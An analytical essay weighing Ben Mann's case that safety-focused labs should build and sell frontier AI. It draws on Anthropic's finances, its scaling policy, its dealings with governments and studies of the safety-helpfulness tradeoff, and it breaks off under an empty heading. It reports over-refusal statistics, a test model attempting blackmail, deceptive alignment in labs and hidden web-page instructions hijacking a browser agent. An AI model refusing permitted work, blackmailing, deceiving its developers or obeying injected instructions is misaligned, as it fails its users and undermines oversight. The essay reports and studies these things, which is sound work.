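# Ben Mann's case for safety-focused labs building frontier AI products

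## What Mann argues and how he came to it

Ben Mann is an engineer who helped build GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. He has worked at Anthropic since it was founded in January 2021, and he started its product team. Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models and presents itself as a company that puts safety first. Mann argues that a lab with that priority should train models as capable as anyone's and sell products built on them, because the sales pay for safety research and the lab's standing gives it influence over governments and the rest of the industry.

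The position needs a defence because the people who hold it also think the technology could be catastrophic. Mann has put the chance of an existential catastrophe or another extremely bad outcome from AI at between 0 and 10%. The usual objection is that another strong lab worsens racing, in which AI developers move faster or take fewer precautions because they fear being overtaken.

The *frontier* is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Alignment* means both making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend and the research on how to do so.

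### From GPT-3 to Anthropic Labs

Mann gave the fullest statement of his view in a July 2025 conversation with the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, which Thompson (2025), in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, transcribed with speech-recognition software. Mann says that he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* around 2016, was struck by how hard it would be to give a machine human values, and decided at once to join OpenAI, then a small research lab. He worked on both the research and the commercial side there before Anthropic existed. He was one of the first-listed authors on the GPT-3 paper, gave demonstrations that helped OpenAI raise a billion dollars from Microsoft, and moved the model onto Microsoft's servers.

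Mann's account of leaving OpenAI centres on a remark by Sam Altman, its chief executive, that the company had three "tribes", for safety, research and startup work, which had to keep one another in check. Mann thought this the wrong way to run an organisation whose stated mission was a safe transition to advanced AI. When the tribes' aims conflicted, he and his colleagues felt that safety was not the top priority. He concedes that OpenAI's choices made sense for anyone who expected safety to be easy or a disaster to be extremely unlikely. This is one side's recollection of a dispute, and its publisher slightly exaggerates it. Mann says the people who left were basically the leads of OpenAI's safety teams, but Lenny's Newsletter, in its blurb for *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, describes them as "the entire safety team".

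At Anthropic he held, by his own count, something like 15 jobs, including a spell running security. The one that matters most here is the product team, which he says he built from nothing after persuading the whole company that it could not remain a research outfit only. Anthropic had in fact tried holding back. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research, as it recounts in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay setting out its strategy. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. Around 2024 Mann started Labs, a team that turns research into products. Claude Code, a programming agent, came from Labs, as did the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. (Thompson's software often prints "Claude" where Mann means Claude Code; *Benjamin Mann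 on Anthropic and AGI* (2025), a summary based on another transcript, has the full name.)

Mann does not control Anthropic. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus filed on 26 October 2026, a single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Seven co-founders decide how to cast those votes, and Mann is not among them. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the footnote that leaves him out, which describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder". A spokesperson said it was still fair to call him a co-founder and that his role had not changed. He now leads Labs with Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram. Mann therefore speaks as an early insider with long experience of the products, but his statements do not commit Anthropic to anything. Where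 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says something different, Amodei's statement is the better guide to policy.

### What the products are for

Rachitsky asked what listeners who worry about AI could do, and Mann replied that they need not become researchers. He no longer does AI research and instead builds products, which he called the company's "economic engine". He said that without these products, and without people using them all over the world, Anthropic would lack the "mindshare, policy influence, and revenue to fund our future safety research". Mindshare and policy influence depend on people knowing and using Claude, which a lab funded by donations could not easily arrange.

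Mann argues that Anthropic gains policy influence partly by publishing embarrassing results about its own models, such as an experiment in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer in an invented scenario. He says policymakers value the candour and that it helps explain why Washington trusts the company. He also wants other labs to learn of the risks. Mann uses the same example to give a scientific reason for being at the frontier, which is that Anthropic should have the best models so that its staff can "exercise them in laboratory settings" and find the dangers before anyone encounters them outside the lab.

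Mann says that he and his colleagues at first expected a choice between safety and the company's progress, "one or the other". Researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the capability, usefulness or speed lost by making a model safer. One familiar form is *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses harmless requests. By 2025, Mann thought the relation between safety and progress was "kind of convex", meaning that work on one goal helps with the other.

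Mann's first piece of evidence is Claude 3 Opus, the model that he says finally brought Anthropic to the frontier. Users loved its character, which he attributes directly to alignment research by Amanda Askell and others on what it means for a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Part of that research was about how to refuse a request so that the person understands why and does not feel shut out.

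The second is *Constitutional AI*, a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. In Mann's description, the model first answers a request such as "write me a story" as it would by default. It then works out which principles apply, perhaps one against hate speech, and checks whether the answer complies. If it does not, the model writes a critique and then a revised answer. The engineers discard the critique and train the model to give the revised answer directly. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace some of the ratings that human workers would otherwise supply. People still choose the principles. Mann also sees a commercial benefit, since customers can read the principles and decide whether they trust a model trained on them.

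These recollections come from someone with a product to sell, and they cover the part of safety work that users are most likely to enjoy. A pleasant character and graceful refusals could well pay for themselves, but that doesn't mean that delaying a release or spending scarce computing power on tests would too. Amodei has sounded less comfortable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports that he admitted the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

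Mann's own example of restraint also supports complementarity. Anthropic built a prototype of a consumer application that let Claude operate a person's computer, but could not make it safe enough, so it released the ability only to developers, through its programming interface. That had a commercial cost, at least for a while. A month before the Rachitsky conversation, Mann had discussed the same problem with Sarah Guo and Elad Gil on the podcast No Priors. In the description of that episode, *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025), Anthropic is "racing to solve AI safety" before it deploys agents that control computers. Mann told Rachitsky that such agents would be Anthropic's "huge opportunity", because nobody will hand over their passwords to an agent they do not trust. Here safety work opens the market, which is a better argument for complementarity than Claude's charm. But it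 also means that the company gets the commercial reward once somebody there decides the problem is solved.

### Three guesses about how hard alignment is

Whether any of this is a good plan depends on how difficult alignment turns out to be. Mann borrows Anthropic's framework from *Core views*, which divides the possibilities into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the remaining dangers include deliberate misuse and economic upheaval. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one. Anthropic says its job would then be to gather the evidence and warn others, so that the world's institutions can prevent the development of dangerous AI.

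Mann thinks the middle scenario is the most likely. He cites deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing another, as evidence against the easy scenario. He first says that researchers have seen this "in the wild" and then, more accurately, that it happened in laboratory settings. He doubts the hardest scenario because Anthropic's techniques seem to him to be working. If that scenario turned out to be true, he says, the task would be to prove that safe AI is impossible and get the world to slow down. He expects that would be extremely hard, though he takes some hope from the record on nuclear weapons.

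Mann's case for products is strongest in the middle scenario and much weaker in the other two. If alignment is easy, extra research money adds little safety, and a safety-focused lab is just another company selling useful software. If alignment is impossible, the research cannot achieve its main purpose, and each stronger model brings the danger nearer. Revenue would still pay for gathering evidence that development must stop, but the company gathering it would depend on selling the technology. Another well-funded team could plausibly change the result only in the middle scenario. Mann adds that the field is tiny. In 2025 he guessed that fewer than a thousand people worldwide worked on safety, in an industry investing about $300 billion a year.

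Mann's reason for setting the hardest scenario aside is weaker than he makes it sound. Anthropic warns in *Core views* that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that it should assume it may be in a pessimistic one until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. One would expect success with today's models in either case, so that success should only slightly change the estimate of how likely the hardest scenario is.

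Mann warns that in the middle scenario "things will not go well" if developers take only "the economically maximizing set of actions". So he does not think the market will reward safety enough by itself, despite what he says about convexity. The company has to make money but sometimes turn down chances to make more, and the product argument doesn't ensure that it will.

### The argument in five premises

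Mann makes these points at different moments in a long conversation. Put in order, they come to this:

1. Important safety research needs frontier models.
2. Products pay for the models and the research.
3. Frontier standing gives a lab influence over rivals and governments.
4. Safety and helpfulness support each other, so a lab can put safety first and still keep up.
5. These gains exceed any racing that the lab adds.

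If all five hold, a safety-focused lab should build frontier models and sell products based on them.

The second and fourth premises are Mann's almost word for word. He states the first briefly, and Anthropic argues it at length in *Core views*. Mann makes the third premise about governments, but the stronger version about rivals is Amodei's. Amodei calls it the *race to the top*, meaning that a lab behaves responsibly at the frontier to press competitors to do the same. The commentary *Two Anthropics* treats this as the half that Amodei's founding thesis mainly depends on. Mann does not use the phrase with Rachitsky, but talks about informing other labs and says little about pressuring them.

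He does not defend the fifth premise in that conversation, though the conclusion needs it. The premise depends on a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if the lab had not existed or had not built frontier products. In *Core views*, Anthropic says it must avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology, and it calls this a balancing act. One way it intends to limit this is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a published policy that ties the safeguards on its models to how dangerous their abilities are. Mann explained the policy's levels to Rachitsky. Level 3, where he placed the models of mid-2025, carries perhaps a little risk of harm. Level 4 means significant loss of life if someone misuses the model, and level 5 means possible extinction, through misuse or through the model acting on its own aims. In July 2026 he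 also signed an open letter from AI company employees to the US government about pacing AI development, so he does not think the speed of the race is beyond anyone's control.

The premises are partly independent. If the first is false, frontier products might still be worth having for the influence they bring, but the scientific reason for building them disappears and the fifth premise becomes much harder to satisfy.

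### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking so. The worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers have to learn how methods and dangers change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing proof will have to come from them.

Mann's best evidence concerns the second of these. At OpenAI, his colleagues tried a safety technique called debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question so that a judge can more easily find the flaw in a bad answer. The models were not good enough, and the work produced basically no results. He says the technique now works. Constitutional AI also needs capable models, because a model must recognise a fault in its answer before it can correct it.

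But this shows only that the research needs capable models, not that it needs frontier ones. Debate failed because the models of the time fell below a fixed level of ability, which a lab some distance behind the leaders will also reach. A frontier lab reaches it sooner, and that head start is worth more if superintelligence is close. It could matter a great deal on Mann's forecasts. He thought it reasonable to put even odds on superintelligence within a handful of years, perhaps by 2028, and he expects that afterwards it will probably be too late to align the models.

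Some work does require the newest models. One example is the test Mann mentions of whether a model helps people towards a biological weapon, which compares people using the model with people using an ordinary search engine. Results from last year's model are weak evidence about this year's. The testers need access to the model, ideally before its release, but they do not need to have trained it. Similarly, a researcher with ordinary access can run the blackmail experiment by writing a fictional scenario and recording what the model does. Anthropic itself announced in *Core views* that it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. However, outside testers depend on the developer to grant access and not withdraw it.

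Anthropic responds to this in a footnote, arguing that access through a programming interface is not enough for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or reinforcement learning, and that a lab must develop systems internally for this work. An ordinary interface is indeed not enough, because it returns answers without showing how the model produces them. But a lab does not necessarily have to develop the model itself. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), outsiders can examine and retrain it. They are limited to the models developers choose to publish, though, which may be less capable than the best private ones.

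Much useful work can be done with even less capable models. Some of Anthropic's staff found interpretable circuits in image-recognition models before the company existed. They then extended the approach to small language models, where they discovered a mechanism that seems to account for much of a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt. Anthropic prefers weak models for studying how deception or strategic planning might arise. It proposes to train those traits deliberately into models too limited to be dangerous, and says it does not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.

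A narrower premise still holds. Testing the newest systems for new dangers requires access to them, and trying out training methods on the strongest models requires control over their training. Researchers can do much of their interpretability work and deliberate study of bad behaviour on smaller or open models, though the findings may not carry over to the strongest ones.

Even the narrower premise doesn't settle who should own the frontier model. OpenAI's safety teams already had one, since they worked at the company that trained GPT-3. Mann's complaint was about priorities, and Anthropic likewise asks for an institution that can both work with large models and prioritise safety. So the case for a separate lab rests on a judgment that existing developers would neither do enough safety research themselves nor give others the access to do it. Mann's evidence is his experience of one company,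 OpenAI, up to about the end of 2020.

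## What company and industry records show about money and influence

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which required it to disclose its accounts. Readers can use them to check fairly directly the second premise, that products pay for the models and the research. The third premise, about influence, is harder to check because nobody can observe how the past five years would have gone without Anthropic.

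### Who has been paying

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million the following year, and then to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The 2026 figures are much larger. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) covers the first half of the year, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers the third-quarter results, which Anthropic added in an amendment on 2 November. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile written for investors, gives the nine-month totals.

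| 2026, billions of dollars | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 16.29 | 16.96 | 33.24 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 8.95 | 9.86 | 18.81 |
| All operating expenses (revenue plus operating loss) | 16.98 | 17.52 | 34.50 |
| Operating loss | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| Share of expenses that revenue covered | 96% | 97% | 96% |

So in 2026 sales have paid for nearly everything, including research. Most of the $104 billion net loss is an accounting effect. About $94 billion of it comes from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, chiefly because Anthropic became more valuable. Operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, though Franzen notes that the timing of customers' and suppliers' payments raised the first-half figure.

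Research takes the larger part of the computing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the first-half bill went on serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion, which leaves at most about $6.5 billion of computing for research, or 40% of revenue. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. That is more than the whole computing bill, so it may be total research spending, with salaries.)

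Mann's phrase "economic engine" is therefore a fair description of Anthropic in 2026, but it fits the early years badly. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first funding round of $124 million in 2021, and Anthropic published its Constitutional AI paper in December 2022, three months before it put Claude on general sale. Investors funded some of the safety research Mann is proudest of before Anthropic had a product. He could reasonably reply that $124 million is no longer enough to compete at the frontier. In that case, products are needed mainly because frontier models are expensive, so the second premise depends heavily on the first.

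Investors have put far more into Anthropic than it has used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, the company planned to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Two days later it had sold 956 million at $83, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). The sale added about $79 billion before fees.

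It needs the money to meet purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and $447.5 billion before 2031.

As a rough calculation, if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year, and costs other than computing stayed at about $23 billion a year, excluding a non-cash charge for donations, sales would cover roughly three-quarters of the next year's bills. Savings would easily cover the rest. Through 2030, though, the bills would total about $540 billion and sales about $290 billion. The gap of around $250 billion is larger than the roughly $211 billion that Anthropic holds after the share sale. I would not treat flat revenue as a forecast, since quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

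 Still, the plan works only if sales keep growing.

Kahn points out that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its computing bill regardless. Contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion at the end of September, under 2% of the commitments. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". This matters for the safety case as well as for shareholders, because a lab in that position can delay one product for a few months but would find a long pause in sales very hard to survive.

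Anthropic has some legal protection from its shareholders, but it still needs money for computing. Anthropic explains on the cover of its prospectus that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect and remove most of the board.

The accounts sort costs by computing, staff and sales, and don't list safety research separately. They show that products fund research in general, most of which presumably goes into making the next model stronger. To check Mann's claim about "future safety research", one would want to know the share of staff, money or computing that safety teams receive. A lab could publish that share without revealing much to rivals.

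According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion, more than its operating loss for the same period, so enforcing the rules strictly would cost the company money. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear such costs.

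### Two decisions to hold back

Release decisions are a better test of a company's priorities than budgets, because they can force a choice between safety and sales. Mann cites a computer-control feature that Anthropic released to developers in October 2024 while holding back a consumer version. OpenAI launched a consumer agent of this kind, Operator, in January 2025. That August, Anthropic began a small trial of a browser agent and published the results of its own test attacks on it. Instructions hidden on web pages hijacked the agent in 23.6% of attempts before Anthropic added defences, and in 11.2% afterwards.

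Those numbers make Mann's account believable, since an agent that strangers can hijack one time in nine is not safe enough to be given access to people's bank accounts. A sceptic would answer that Anthropic gave up little, because developers were already its main customers and could build the feature into products for the public. The delay also did not keep such agents off the market, since a rival released one within three months.

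The Mythos models involved more money and more danger. Anthropic had the first one in February 2026 and announced it in April, but said the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws made it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. In June it released Fable, which uses the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, including restrictive ones on biology.

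Ben Thompson, a business analyst, takes a sceptical view in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. He sympathises with people who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, and he asks why a company that thinks Mythos so dangerous would release Fable. He thinks the reason is commercial, because rivals soon copy a model, so a lab has to own the product that people work in. It also needs data from real use to improve its next model. He notes that Anthropic began keeping Fable users' data for 30 days, even where it had promised businesses that it would keep none. Anthropic gave safety as the reason and said it would not train on the data, but Thompson suspects that it eventually will.

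He does not accuse the company of lying. He found Fable very impressive and accepts that the cautious release may have been justified. He thinks Anthropic's staff sincerely believe that they alone take the danger seriously enough, and he calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that their safety policies keep turning out to be good for business.

The coincidence is less perfect than Thompson suggests. Mowshowitz lists the data-retention rule among Fable's problems in the third quarter, when growth slowed, although he also blames unpopular models and stronger competition. But the hold itself had no obvious cost. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, which covers most of the period when the public could not use Mythos. Anthropic was also short of computing power, and a company that cannot meet demand for its existing models loses less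 by withholding a new one. The hold is decent evidence that Anthropic will wait a few months when it sees a specific danger, but not strong evidence of what it would do if waiting meant falling behind.

### Whether rivals followed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025, Meta published a framework and xAI released a draft. Like Anthropic's policy, these documents all tie safeguards to tests for dangerous abilities, so they appear to be examples of the race to the top.

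The order of events alone is limited evidence that Anthropic's policy influenced its rivals. The evidence would be stronger if a rival had named the policy as its reason, or had acted when nobody else was asking it to. But governments were asking for such policies. Britain requested them from the leading developers before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework came out four days before sixteen companies promised, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, to publish such documents by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs within days of that deadline, and the pledge explains their timing much better than Anthropic's example does.

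Anthropic may still have shaped what the governments asked for. It had shown that a leading developer could publish such a policy and stay in business, which made the request easier to make and harder to refuse. But part of the credit belongs to METR, a non-profit evaluation group, then called ARC Evals, that trains no frontier models. METR helped develop the idea and promoted it across the industry. Most likely, an outside group and a willing company produced a template, and governments then spread it. This supports a modest version of the third premise, that Anthropic sped up the practice and influenced its form.

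The content of the policies is a harder test of Mann's case, and the evidence from it is worse for him. The original RSP committed Anthropic to pause training or deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever competitors did. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports.

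Anthropic's reasons were that tests for dangerous abilities had turned out to be ambiguous, that governments had not moved towards strong rules, and that no company could meet some of the highest security standards without state help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. He and his colleagues argue that the world may end up less safe if a careful lab stops and careless ones continue.

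This is a respectable argument, but any other lab could make it, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some safeguards would reduce risk only if all the relevant developers adopted them. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar protections. Anthropic therefore moved towards its competitors on the most demanding promise in the RSP. Their policies already contained exceptions, and version 3 gave those labs no reason to remove them. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model in the summer of 2026 at the US government's request, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

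Outside graders ranked Anthropic first by a small margin in the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, for which the Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade companies' practices. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The five other companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, were in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The grades came out before Anthropic gave up its pledge. The top three may have scored similarly because good practice spreads among labs that watch one another, or because they faced the same governments and customers. The other companies' lower grades suggest that the pressure to adopt good practice doesn't reach very far.

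### Sacramento and Washington

The best evidence that safety-focused labs can influence governments comes from California. Its law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, while technology trade groups were lobbying against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it three weeks later. The endorsement let legislators say that a frontier developer could work under the rules, which a think tank's endorsement could not have done.

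Its effect on the outcome is less clear. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency rules much like those in SB 53. The law also lets each company decide what its framework says and rewrite it later, as long as the company publishes the change and the reasons for it. SB 53 therefore legally requires the part of the RSP that survived version 3, but it would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping the other part.

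Mann said in July 2025 that Anthropic had earned trust in Washington. His claim had some support at the time, because the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million that same month. But Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts of the same size, so the Pentagon evidently did not require companies to be candid about blackmail by their models.

The relationship then broke down. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic insisted on limits covering mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI said that its contract contained similar limits, which could be a sign that Anthropic's position had spread. Even so, Anthropic had lost a customer by refusing,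 and a competitor was ready to take the business.

In June, Anthropic had a dispute with the Commerce Department. Days after Fable's release, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and it restored them on 1 July. In a statement quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it saw had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing, had apparently reported the problem.

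Thompson finds it ironic that Anthropic is fighting a government for doing what the company's own warnings seem to call for. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic wanted careful, predictable rules and got an abrupt order with no detailed explanation. Either way, Anthropic had helped persuade officials that frontier models could be dangerous, but it could not control how they acted on that belief. Mann treats these two kinds of influence as one. Thompson adds that the company had weakened its own position. At Fable's launch, it said it would quietly make the model worse at helping to build rival AI systems. It soon agreed to do this openly, but it had already shown that it was willing to alter a product without telling the buyer, which is close to what the Pentagon had said it feared.

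Franzen reports that by October the Federal Trade Commission was also seeking information from Anthropic about consumer protection and product safety. "Trusted" is no longer a good description of the company, though none of this proves that officials ignore it, since a government may distrust a firm and still borrow its ideas.

Anthropic has also drafted a federal AI bill, which it had been circulating confidentially in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording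 was "not precise enough" and promised to change it. Unless the new text exempts SB 53, the company could help undo the state law that is its clearest success.

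## What experiments show about safety and helpfulness

Mann's fourth premise, that safety and helpfulness support each other, is easier to test than his claim about influence, because researchers can train the same model with and without a safety measure and compare the results. But his term "convex" combines three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that safety training makes a model only slightly less useful. Researchers can check this by comparing a model before and after the training, on ordinary tasks and on harmless requests that look suspicious. Mann also suggests that customers prefer the safer model. Testing that would require observing which model people choose when the options are about equally capable and cost about the same. His most ambitious claim is that whatever makes a model pleasant and trustworthy also lowers the risk of catastrophe. In *Anthropic’s Benjamin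 Mann* he grants that the two may look "quite disconnected", but he says both depend on an AI that understands what people want and not just what they literally ask for. A proper test would examine how such a model behaves when it could do great harm and believes nobody is watching.

(Convexity in the mathematical sense would not help him much. If the achievable combinations of safety and usefulness form a convex set, any blend of two achievable combinations is achievable too, but at the edge of the set more of one can still mean less of the other. Better methods can move the edge outwards, though, and that seems closer to what he has in mind.)

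### The studies Mann co-wrote

Mann is an author of three early Anthropic papers that measured how safety methods affect a model's performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a very gentle method. They put a 4,600-word text before each request, containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On two sets of Python programming problems, the text made small models considerably worse, apparently by confusing them, but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it made models of every size slightly worse. The researchers warn that more intensive methods might reduce performance more.

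Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a more intensive method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They paid workers to talk to a model and choose between pairs of replies. A second model, called a preference model, learned to predict those choices, and its scores then served as the reward in training. The effect again depended on model size. Averaged over seven standard language tests, small models lost accuracy, while the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models gained some. Programming followed the same pattern, although giving the programming model a suitable prompt without this training worked slightly better. Bai, Jones and colleagues answer the question of whether alignment training damages the abilities of large models with "an almost-categorical no".

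However, helpfulness and harmlessness did conflict. A preference model trained only on choices about helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the more harmless reply, and vice versa. Larger models learned better from a mixture of the two kinds of data. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

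Some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to their instructions for the harmlessness task, which had workers pick the *worse* reply. Models therefore learned what to avoid, but not how to answer an awkward question well. Refusing was an easy way to score well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness requests partly fixed the problem.

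Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to reduce the evasiveness. They first trained a model on its own corrected answers, then had a model judge pairs of replies against the written principles. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which they combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants trained on human feedback alone, and it almost never evaded a question. With too much training, it became preachy and told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

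That is a real improvement in the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness, though the measurement somewhat overstates it. The researchers had told the raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, and the method was designed to make replies less evasive. All three studies also used models far weaker than today's and focused on harms that a paid rater could spot in a short conversation.

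### What a small refusal rate means

Anthropic now relies partly on safeguards outside the model. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones, such as those about chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

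The replacement needs much less computing, adding only about 1%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that engineers first tried a classifier that reads each answer together with its question. It caught more attacks but needed 50% more computing. They then added a first check that uses little computing. It looks at patterns inside Claude as it works, and only suspicious exchanges go on to the classifier. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the finished system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. The first check grew out of interpretability research, so this is a good example for Mann of safety research that improved the product.

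Even 0.05% is a lot of people at Claude's scale. Suppose users send 100 million harmless requests a day (an invented figure). The newer system would wrongly refuse

100,000,000 × 0.0005 = 50,000 requests a day,

compared with 380,000 at the earlier rate of 0.38%. If chance alone decided who got them, someone sending 20 requests a day would meet one about every hundred days and hardly notice.

But refusals don't fall at random. Suppose biology makes up half a percent of those requests, or 500,000 a day, and all 50,000 refusals fall there. Then the model refuses one biology request in ten. A biologist using a model to run a long series of steps could lose the whole job to a single refusal. A product can therefore have a low average refusal rate and still be unusable for some professions.

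### Biologists pay most

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals in biology across 19 models available in May 2026. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks. The versions kept the same kind of task but changed the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or a toxin or protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. They ran every version five times on every model.

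The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher on Anthropic's service than elsewhere, with a wide margin of error (roughly 6 to 78 after allowing for the small number of models). Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% carried the same reason code, so the researchers infer that a filter on the service was responsible, rather than Claude's own judgment of each case.

A high refusal rate would be defensible if the refused requests were risky. To measure this, Weidener and colleagues took the share of the riskiest versions that a model refused and subtracted the share of harmless versions it refused. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses everything gets 0. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus without refusing more of the riskiest requests, so the added refusals must have been of harmless requests. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787. On a separate set of 15 requests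 that any careful model should refuse, Grok and all four Claude models refused every time.

This suggests that Anthropic could refuse fewer biologists without helping more people who openly ask for something dangerous. Those 15 prompts did not test disguised requests, so Anthropic may still need a broad filter against attackers who use them. Heavy refusal is not limited to safety-focused labs, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the main set. The researchers have some stake in the complaint because they work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into such refusals themselves.

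In October 2026, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic's record (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei admits that the biology safeguards block legitimate researchers and that competitors use this as a selling point against Anthropic. He thinks the safeguards are still justified, because trials had shown Claude giving worrying amounts of help and the company had blocked what looked like attempts to misuse it for bioweapons.

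Amodei was arguing that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety, so he had a reason to emphasize them, but the refusal measurements support him. To show that the company is sincere, he lists safety measures that hurt it commercially, including the delay to Mythos. These examples are hard to reconcile with Mann's convexity claim, since there would be none if safety always paid for itself.

### The tax on reasoning

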